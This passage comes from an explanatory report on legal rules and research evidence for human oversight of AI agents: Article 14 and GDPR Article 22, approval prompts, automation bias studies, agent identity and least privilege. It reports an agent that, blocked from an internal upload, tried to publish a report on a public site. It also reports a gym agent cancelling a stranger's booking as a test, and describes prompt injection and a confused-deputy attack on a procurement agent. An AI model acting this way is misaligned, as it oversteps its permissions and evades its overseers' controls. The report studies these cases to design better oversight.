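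A checklist for recruiters in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) also leans towards approval. Its first question on Article 14 is whether the design keeps a human in control of individual decisions. But another question is whether oversight happens after each critical step or only at the end, which suggests either might be acceptable.

Nannini and colleagues offer the most convincing interpretation of Article 14. In their view, it does not require approval in general, but the provider's risk assessment may show that a particular action needs it. Their examples are emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to live databases and releases of code. If such an action cannot be undone, and reviewing it afterwards would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the system must let a person intervene in real time, for example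 through a confirmation prompt. This interpretation fits the requirement that measures be commensurate with risk, and it explains why a regulator might reasonably want approval for decisions on social aid but not for everything. However, they are wrong to call the obligation absolute for biometric identification, since there are exceptions for police and border control.

On this reading, the recruitment agent could book interviews without asking anyone, but a careful provider would probably require a person to approve rejections. Although the employer can withdraw a rejection, an applicant who has meanwhile accepted a worse job may not be able to undo that decision.

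Requiring human approval for every action could breach Article 14. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats a pause before high-risk actions as a direct implementation of the article, but argues that sending every action to a reviewer satisfies the letter of the law "while defeating its purpose". Blanket review may not satisfy the letter either, because the article requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system, and approval fatigue could prevent that.

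When agents act too fast for anyone to follow, some scholars propose overseeing them through decisions made beforehand. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency. Nobody can correct the braking as it happens, but a person can set the distance that triggers it, see how the car behaves and adjust the setting. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that setting limits this way is compatible with Article 14, but leaves open whether the provider or the deployer should be responsible for it. Such limits are unlikely to be enough on their own, because Article 14 also requires oversight during use and a way to stop the system, but they would reduce the number of actions a person has to watch.

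Others want a decision on every action, though not necessarily by a person. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum that also promotes an open-source tool, proposes that software permit, deny or refer each consequential action and record the reason. A supporter of the idea compares it with banks, which score every transaction by computer and show staff only a small fraction. Remy Wehrung, a critic in the same thread, replies that checking each action can distract from the earlier question of why an agent was given its permissions, and that somebody should have to justify letting it read, export and delete data if it can do all three.

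### The unfinished standard

The EU intends a technical standard to supply the detail that Article 14 lacks. A harmonised standard is one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. Following one is voluntary, but a provider that does so is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

Human oversight is now covered by a separate European draft standard, prEN 18229-3, though many commentators still cite prEN 18229-1. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, originally planned to cover logging, transparency and oversight together in prEN 18229-1, but the draft they released for comment in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published prEN 18229-3 on 7 August, and the German comment period ends on 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*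 (2026).

The table of contents that DIN released for the draft lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Prior approval has no category of its own, and a heading about preventing the release of unreviewed outputs appears only in the part on remote biometric identification. The draft also has a clause on what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which suggests that not every action has to wait for a person. Headings are weak evidence of what the clauses require, but these are consistent with the view that Article 14 is mainly about the power to intervene.

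CEN and CENELEC can publish certain delayed drafts without a formal final vote if the comment stage ends in approval, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They then hold comments from that stage for the next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, providers could be following a first edition with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

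### When a human role is too thin to count

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers many decisions that agents might make. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result.

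The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person at the end of the process who changes nothing. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines adopted in 2018, which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. After a bank refused an applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case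 had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's final step had counted as the decision, nobody would have been responsible for explaining the score.

Under the judgment, even if a manager signs every rejection, a recruitment agent's ranking could already count as the decision if the manager nearly always follows it. The Court did not specify what percentage would be too high. To show that its reviewers influence decisions, a deployer would need to know how often they disagree with the agent and why, though a low rate of disagreement could also mean that the agent is usually right.

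Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22, because a prepared overseer outside the process can do more good than a formal participant who approves everything. They may well be right about the quality of oversight, but the articles impose different requirements, and the use of an agent can comply with one while breaching the other. If the recruitment agent sends rejections by itself while an excellent supervisor monitors it, the provider may have done all that Article 14 requires. But applicants whose cases the supervisor never looked at have still received solely automated decisions, so the employer has infringed Article 22 unless an exception applies. The dispute over Article 14 may therefore matter less than it seems for decisions about individuals, because the GDPR often requires a person to make them anyway.

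American law has a more exact definition of the human role. California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 on automated technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions in lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. For a human to count as involved, they must meet three conditions:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information
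- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. If a business's reviewers meet the conditions in the definition, the rules do not apply, and the business need not give the notices or offer the opt-outs they otherwise require. Businesses therefore have a reason to employ competent reviewers, but also to exaggerate what those reviewers do. The EU's AI Act does not create this incentive to exaggerate, because a high-risk system remains high-risk however well people supervise it.

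### What AI developers require of their customers

The three largest American developers of AI models also set rules for high-stakes uses in their usage policies. They revise them often, so a deployer needs to check the version its contract refers to.

Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in September 2025, has the most specific requirements. They apply to advice and decisions that directly affect people in fields such as law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing. A qualified professional in the field must review the content or decision before the customer sends it out or finalizes it, and the customer must disclose that it uses AI. Anthropic said when announcing that version that these requirements cover consumer-facing uses, not dealings between businesses.

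OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Its list of areas is longer than Anthropic's and includes critical infrastructure, migration and law enforcement. It does not describe the reviewer, although a separate rule on tailored legal or medical advice requires the appropriate involvement of a licensed professional. Google's policy of December 2024 forbids automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk domains "without human supervision". An employee who watches the agent and can step in might satisfy this requirement, which is looser than one for human review.

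Whether the employer is in breach could therefore depend on which company's model the recruitment agent runs on. If the agent sends rejections while an experienced recruiter watches, the employer has probably complied with Google's terms but probably broken Anthropic's, because nobody reviewed each decision before it became final.

None of these companies is well placed to find out. A developer can see the requests its model receives and the replies it gives, subject to its privacy terms with the customer, but the review happens afterwards in the customer's office. Timing might provide some evidence. If an agent asks to send a rejection letter and receives confirmation a fifth of a second later, no person read the letter before the confirmation. But the customer's software may have queued it for a recruiter to read that afternoon, and the developer would see the same exchange. Reliable detection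 would probably require a complaint, a lawsuit or an audit of the customer's records.

Contracts could do more if they included commitments whose cost depends on the outcome. A party that made such a commitment would have a financial reason to keep the human fallback working, whether or not anyone was checking. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* discusses these commitments and argues that their value is limited by the size of the sum a court will enforce.

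### Two reviewers who fall short

The word "effective" in Article 14 is easiest to test on people who have only some of what an overseer needs. A head of recruitment might have twenty years' experience and full power to overturn the agent, but only three hours to approve 600 rejections, which is 18 seconds for each. A temporary worker might have a whole day for ten applications, but have never done the job in question and not know what the agent's score measures.

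The temporary worker is the easier case. The employer breached Article 26 by assigning someone without the necessary competence and, arguably, without the necessary training. The provider may have done nothing wrong, since it can explain the score but can't supply knowledge of the trade. The worker would not count as involved under California's rules, which require someone who can interpret the output. The assignment also breaches Anthropic's policy, which calls for a qualified professional. Under OpenAI's general rule, the worker's day of reading might well count as human review.

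The head of recruitment comes much closer to meeting the formal requirements. She has competence, training and authority, and Article 26 does not mention time. The best argument against her employer is that "support" has to include a manageable workload, and that nobody can effectively oversee a system at 18 seconds a case. The draft European standard has clauses headed "Reaction timeframe" and "Overload and conflict", so its drafters evidently saw the problem. She would probably also fail under California's rules, because she cannot analyse the output and other relevant information in 18 seconds. Her checks meet Anthropic's requirement if such a brief look counts as a review.

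A regulator would find an overworked overseer harder to detect than an unqualified one, because qualifications appear in a personnel file, while an excessive workload shows up only when somebody compares the number of approvals with the hours worked. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers checklists that could include the skills an overseer needs and the longest time anyone should spend on the task. It warns that such lists could grow indefinitely, and that a company could complete one without reducing the risks the EU AI Act is meant to address. The alternative to a checklist is to test whether oversight works.

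AESIA suggests one such test. The provider builds in a mode that makes deliberate mistakes, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, and the deployer checks whether staff notice. The mode should run only in a test environment to avoid causing real harm. The test would quickly show that the temporary worker misses mistakes. But the head of recruitment might spot every planted error in a quiet training room and miss the same errors during a normal afternoon's work, so the test would have to reproduce her workload as well as the agent's mistakes.

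## Approval before an agent acts

Whether Article 14 requires prior approval is debatable, but the guidance written for agents explicitly calls for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want prior approval for high-impact actions, as well as checkpoints wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as before a system reset, a transfer of data out of the network or the deletion of critical records. They also want requests to delete logs quarantined until a person has reviewed them, which would have protected the firewall logs in their example of the patching agent.

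IMDA's longer list of cases that need human approval includes high-stakes actions such as editing sensitive data, irreversible ones such as sending a message or making a payment, and unusual behaviour, such as a delivery agent picking a route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain price. If the approvers can't be reached, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, IMDA wants the system to refuse by default.

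The six agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. An agent that misjudges an action is also likely to misjudge whether to ask about it. The gym agent described cancelling a stranger's booking as a test, so it probably would not have thought Andrew needed to approve the cancellation. An attacker who diverts an agent through prompt injection can also tell it not to ask. The rule is simple to apply to fixed categories such as payments, but harder to apply to unusual behaviour, such as the odd delivery route, because software has to recognise it. That software should be separate from the agent and use thresholds the operator has set.

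### The forms approval takes

IMDA describes three forms of approval. For a straightforward action, such as opening a database, the reviewer approves or rejects it. For an agent's plan, letting the reviewer edit the plan before work starts may be more productive. For a high-risk action, an organisation can require the reviewer to write a justification before approving or rejecting it.

CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent built and its own engineers use, shows how the yes-or-no form works in practice. IMDA's case study gives its default settings:

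| What the agent wants to do | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read a file or list a folder | No approval needed |
| Change a file | Approval needed; it lasts for that session |
| Run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) | Approval needed; it can become permanent for a project or a command |
| Fetch something from the web | Approval needed |
| Use an outside tool | Rules allow it, refuse it or ask the user; a newly connected tool server also needs a trust check |

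Users and organisations can relax these settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project that touches live systems. The defaults roughly follow risk, except that permission to change a file expires with the session, while permission to run a shell command, which may be able to delete the same file, can be permanent. CodeBuddy partly compensates for this by asking again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has approved the pattern before. For instance, if a developer has approved a command that downloads documentation and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require fresh approval.

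CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, the agent proposes a dense line of code that backs up a database. According to the explanation, the command will compress the backup, save it under today's date and leave the original unmodified. Most people would find this far easier to assess than the code, but it leaves out that the backup is a second full copy of the data, which somebody will have to protect. If the agent writes such explanations itself, a reviewer who reads nothing else is relying on the agent's own account of what it will do.

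Many prompts are less helpful than this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about coding agents, 31 of which involved uninformative approval requests. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts could show whether the user would be able to recover from the action. The person approving the action could then apply the same reversibility test that organisations already use to decide what needs approval.

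### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of how well people review such prompts. Anthropic published it in August to explain why most approval prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, were being replaced with an automated check on each tool call. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

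The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the check's rate stayed flat.

Even early in a session, when testers had seen few prompts, they let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. Approval fatigue, the obvious explanation for the decline, therefore accounts for only part of the failure, and shorter sessions alone would have left most of the problem in place. Testers may not have read the prompts, not recognised the danger or not cared, and the published figures don't show which.

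### What a person adds to an automated check

Anthropic also reports that the check stopped 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

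The check alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. If a person had also reviewed every prompt, and either the person or the check could have blocked a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, an increase of just over half a percentage point.

A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, but here the testers' mistakes overlapped with the software check's. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. If their successes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16, and a result as low as 6 would rarely occur by chance. The software also caught most of the dangers that testers recognised.

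The result is strong evidence against having people review every action as a backup to a good automated check, but it is much less informative about other ways of combining the two. The testers saw a long run of prompts, nearly all harmless, with no sign of which ones deserved attention. The experiment did not test what happens when engineers see only the few actions that a check has flagged. They would have more time for each action and a reason to be suspicious, but they might also relax, knowing that software had already checked the actions.

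The experiment also did not test dangers that depend on knowledge outside the command. For example, a manager may know that a customer has disputed an invoice, while the payment request looks normal to any software that reads it. The published results leave out how many harmless commands the testers and the check each stopped. This matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

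Medical trials have found something similar, though they measured the quality of diagnosis and treatment decisions, not the blocking of harmful actions. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, summarises three randomised trials of doctors using AI. Doctors often did better with AI than without it, but doctors using AI did not reliably beat the AI working alone in any of the trials.

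### Approvals in ordinary work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This does not by itself show that they are careless, since Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts concern safe, routine commands. Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every prompt if nearly all of them were harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that they are willing to refuse.

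In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. Many rejected plans were probably safe plans for the wrong task, so the rejections don't show that people are thirteen times better at spotting danger in plans.

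Anthropic's other field comparison measured harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It included only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check.

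These percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often agents cause serious harm overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Flagging could also distort the comparison. For instance, if blocked actions make a session more likely to be flagged, the automated group would contain more sessions in which nothing bad happened. The difference is consistent with the experiment, but it does not by itself show that manual approval leads to more harm.

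The company has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells the agent and says that business customers who use the automated check produce about 25% more code changes. The testers had little reason to care, because they were not working on their own projects and a bad command could not damage anything they owned. This probably lowered their score. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and finds automation bias weak or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real jobs. Many of the studies that found a strong effect used online workers with no stake in the result.

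Even so, the gap is too wide for motivation alone to explain. A reviewer could stop six times as many dangerous commands as the average tester and still stop fewer than the check. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, who have no product to sell, 64% of developers said that in their own work they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, the figure was still 61%. Reviewing the code does not make up for careless approval, because the files an agent reads and the commands it runs may leave no trace there.

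Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% reported often approving actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported doing this more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action in the survey. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the association with awareness remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

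Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This advice is hard to justify given a 13.6% success rate, unless review works better when it is rare, deliberate and done by someone responsible for the system. That is plausible, but Anthropic's study provides no evidence for it.

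### Evidence from doctors, recruiters and social workers

In medicine, researchers have tested reviewers with expertise. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors were given the original recommendations, and the other half were given a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors chose to consult the recommendations.

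Doctors given sound recommendations in all six cases scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones in three of the six scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, it was about 28 points on each of them. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not make the doctors immune to automation bias. This is a problem for any provider that hopes to satisfy Article 14 by making overseers aware of that bias.

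Long experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

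Pathologists were harder to mislead in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where they estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. After seeing AI advice, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and a wrong one to a correct one in 29. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right. The pathologists had also made their own estimates first, and people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before seeing it, according to earlier research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026).

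With approval prompts, by contrast, the reviewer sees the agent's proposal before forming a view. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 European Commission experiment on a similar situation. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group received no AI advice, another received advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a system that used both and strongly favoured men.

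The researchers told members of the third group that relying on their system might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many points each applicant gained or lost for gender. The professionals were still as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, at a rate Gaudeul and colleagues put at 55% in both cases, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. They often departed from the AI's advice, but some departures from the fair system's advice served their own prejudices.

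The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in which an algorithm supported social workers in real time as they decided which reports to investigate. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. The workers directed more investigations towards children at greater risk, but did not follow the predictions mechanically. Grimon and Mills estimate that people and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

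Social workers in that trial were already responsible for the decision, and the prediction gave them one more piece of information. A person approving an agent's action is given a finished proposal to accept or reject. This difference may explain much of the contrast with the testers, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The difference suggests that organisations should require approval where the reviewer knows something the agent does not.

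### How much time reviewing takes

Suppose an organisation's agents take 2,000 actions a day and each reviewer can concentrate for six hours. The table shows the staff needed for different levels of care. The 12.5 minutes in two of the rows is the time the doctors in Pakistan had for each case.

| Actions a person reviews each day | Time for each | Total hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
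| All 2,000 | 20 seconds | 11.1 | 2 |
| All 2,000 | 2 minutes | 66.7 | 12 |
| All 2,000 | 12.5 minutes | 416.7 | 70 |
| 40 (2%) | 2 minutes | 1.3 | 1 |
| 40 (2%) | 12.5 minutes | 8.3 | 2 |

Two people could glance at all 2,000 actions or study 40 of them properly. Studying 40 is better if the organisation can pick the right ones. If it picks badly, a dangerous action among the other 1,960 gets no human attention.

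*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that some coding agents produce hundreds of approval prompts in a session. A developer who received 300 in a day would need 100 minutes to spend 20 seconds on each, or ten hours to spend two minutes on each. Unsurprisingly, users turn the prompts off, and 80 of the 290 reports in that paper involved automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

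### Remedies

Reducing the number of checkpoints is the easiest remedy and probably a necessary one, because no other improvement is practical at 2,000 reviews a day. But it isn't enough, because testers missed most dangerous commands even near the start of a session. The remaining prompts also have to look different from routine ones and give the reviewer something concrete to examine. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to files were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review. Careful developers may just be more likely to do both, inspecting changes and reviewing sensitive actions closely, but the finding at least points to a kind of evidence that reviewers use.

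Extra information can help when it is specific to the case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial similar to the earlier one in Pakistan, with 72 doctors trained in AI use and errors in ChatGPT's recommendations for three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they also saw a traffic-light signal and an accuracy rating, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw the recommendations alone, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The benefit depends on the other models detecting ChatGPT's errors.

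The content of an explanation can also affect how well people judge an AI's answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people who had to choose the correct legal provision when reporting illegal online content. Some received a conventional explanation of the AI's answer. Others received "evaluative AI", which sets out evidence for and against the options instead of defending one. When the AI was wrong, the second group's accuracy was 28 percentage points higher. An approval prompt could likewise list reasons to refuse alongside reasons to proceed.

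Requiring a written justification should slow reviewers down, but none of these experiments tested it. If reviewers had to give reasons only for rejection, approval would be the easier choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. IMDA's version avoids this problem by requiring reasons before either decision. It would probably work better if reviewers also wrote down what they expected the agent to do before seeing its proposal, as the research on deciding first suggests.

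Reviewing a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with the plans. But agents don't always keep to their plans, and they typically look for another route when something blocks the first one. At Anthropic, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Nobody reading the original plan would have known to object to this. Plan approval therefore needs a second checkpoint when the agent departs from the plan, and separate approval for any irreversible step within it.

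Organisations also need to know how well their reviewers perform. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, and looking for reviewers whose decisions are far from the norm. A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and a very short response time may indicate fatigue or automation bias. Many organisations would first have to start keeping records, since only 20% of developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited agent actions.

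Neither override rates nor response times show whether decisions were right. If two reviewers each see 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and each rejects 30, both have an override rate of 3%, even if one stops nine of the dangerous actions and the other stops only one. A high rate can be just as misleading. The recruiters and lenders in the European Commission's experiment departed from the AI's advice in up to 45% of cases, which would have looked like vigorous oversight on a dashboard. A long response time may only mean that the reviewer was away, so response times are useful mainly for catching impossibly fast approvals, such as a two-page contract approved in one second.

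Planted test cases better measure whether reviewers decide correctly, because the organisation knows the right answer in advance. AESIA would keep them out of live systems for safety, but Anthropic's method suggests a harmless way to use them there. An employer could change only the text of an approval prompt during a normal working day, so that approval triggers nothing, and learn how an overworked head of recruitment performs on her 400th decision. The employer should also plant harmless cases that look alarming, because otherwise reviewers could pass the test by rejecting anything unfamiliar.

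The main difficulty is that judging one reviewer takes many tests. A reviewer who catches only half of all dangerous actions would still catch at least seven out of ten planted ones about 17% of the time. Ten tests are therefore too few to certify an individual, although pooling results across a team would show sooner whether its approval step works. Planted cases also have to vary, or staff will learn to recognise the tests instead of the danger. Reviewers should see their own results as well. After the recruitment and lending experiment, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommended giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, along with clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

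## Limiting what an agent can reach

An agent with no means of making a payment cannot make one, even if a human reviewer approves it by mistake. But a system can enforce such a limit only if it can tell which agent sent a request and what that agent may do.

Identification establishes which agent is making a request. Authentication checks proof that the request comes from that agent, and authorisation determines whether the agent may do what it requests. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for the US standards institute NIST, treats these as the foundations of governing agents.

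### Why an agent needs its own identity

Giving an agent an employee's password is often the quickest way to get it working. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes this as a common pattern and a bad idea in all contexts. If a purchasing clerk lets an agent use her login to look up delivery dates, identification fails because the company's systems cannot distinguish the agent from the clerk. Authentication fails because the password could have been entered by the clerk, the agent or anyone who copied it from the agent's files. Authorisation fails because the agent has all the clerk's rights, so an agent meant to check deliveries can also approve invoices.

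If an invoice turns out to be fraudulent, the company cannot tell whether the clerk or the agent approved it. The clerk could blame the agent for a payment she made herself, or be blamed for one she never saw. Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation, which means whoever carried out an action cannot credibly deny it. NIST notes that financial transactions and the sharing of health information particularly depend on it.

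The same problem arises even without a shared password when an agent runs on an employee's computer under the employee's user account. The agent can then act in the employee's name and has much the same access. Many developers prefer this setup because it is convenient.

Companies have even less control over agents that belong to their customers. A gym or a shop may not be able to tell a customer's agent from the customer, especially if the agent logs in with the customer's password. According to NIST, the standards body FIDO is looking at ways to give agents their own credentials, tied to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage.

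### How the mechanisms work

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to give every agent a unique cryptographic identity. In a typical design, the agent's software holds a private key, a long secret number, and other systems hold a matching public key. When the agent connects, the other system sends it a random value, which the agent's software signs with the private key. The other system then uses the public key to check the signature. The agent's software never sends the private key, so an eavesdropper learns nothing that would work next time. The agencies also want the agent to check the other system's identity in the same way, which protects it from a fake payroll system.

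Many agents use an API key, a string of characters that a service issues to software. NIST points out that an API key does not prove identity, since anyone who obtains it can use it, and that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A cryptographic key shows which agent is connecting, but not who is responsible for it. For that, an organisation needs a registry that lists each agent with its key and approved role. The six agencies want systems to refuse any agent or key missing from the registry, and staff to check the registry periodically against the agents that are running. IMDA adds that each identity should be traceable to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. It also wants organisations to record whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular person.

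The registry identifies the agent, and the principle of least privilege limits what it can do. As examples of excessive access, the agencies cite a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. An agent working for the purchasing clerk should therefore have only those of the clerk's permissions that the task requires.

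The agencies also recommend that credentials expire when the job is complete and that extra rights for a sub-task end with the sub-task. A thief who copies a credential that lasts a year can use it until someone notices, but one that lasts ten minutes may have expired before the thief tries it. Expiry helps much less if the attacker controls something the agent still uses, because the agent will keep obtaining fresh credentials.

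Finally, a system can check permission on every request instead of once at start-up. For each request, it sends a separate decision service the identity of the agent, on whose behalf it is acting, the action and the record involved. The service checks these against the current policy and approves or refuses the request. The agencies illustrate the risk of checking only at start-up with a customer-support agent that received broad access and then relied on stored permission decisions. An attacker who compromised an outside scheduling component could reach sensitive account functions through the agent, then move on to neighbouring agents that handled billing and refunds. However, if the decision service fails, all the agents that depend on it can be halted.

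None of these mechanisms reveals why an agent is making a request. An agent diverted by prompt injection still has its own key and signs its requests correctly. It would even pass the agencies' recommended test for unmodified code, because the attacker has changed only what the agent reads.

### The procurement agent

The six agencies describe a hypothetical case in which these weaknesses combine. An organisation uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and communicate with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and evaluates those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to modify contracts and approve payments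 without triggering an alert. Detection is delayed because these actions appear in the logs as the work of a trusted agent.

The agencies call this a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted agent that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Their recommendations suggest a remedy for each step.

| What went wrong | What would have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|
| The agent had broad access that nobody reviewed after deployment | Least privilege and regular reviews, so that the agent can match invoices to orders but cannot edit contracts |
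| Other agents trusted it implicitly | A permission check on every request between agents |
| The compromised tool inherited the agent's privileges | A separate identity for the tool, with few permissions and no access to the agent's credentials |
| The agent changed contracts and approved payments for the attacker | A check on who originally made each request, and a short-lived credential for each approved payment |
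| The logs looked legitimate | A record of the whole chain of requests, including the tool's part in it |

The organisation needed to identify the tool separately from the agent, so that the tool's requests did not carry the agent's authority. A stronger key for the agent would not have helped much by itself, because the agent's identity was already trusted and better proof of it would only have made the misleading logs more convincing.

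Checking who originally made the request is the most direct defense against a confused deputy, but it is hard to apply in procurement. A supplier has no authority to approve its own invoice, but the agent's job is to respond to suppliers' invoices, so it would be useless if the system blocked every payment that began with an outsider's message. The system therefore needs evidence that the message cannot supply, such as an existing purchase order, a delivery record and a bank account that the company verified earlier. An attacker would then have to find or create a matching order before the agent could pay a false invoice.

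Splitting the work between agents would also help. The agencies recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. One agent could read vendors' emails and extract the invoice details, and a second, which never sees the emails, could compare those details with the order. An attacker could still send false figures, but would find it much harder to get instructions to the agent that approves payments.

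### Limits in the system and limits in the prompt

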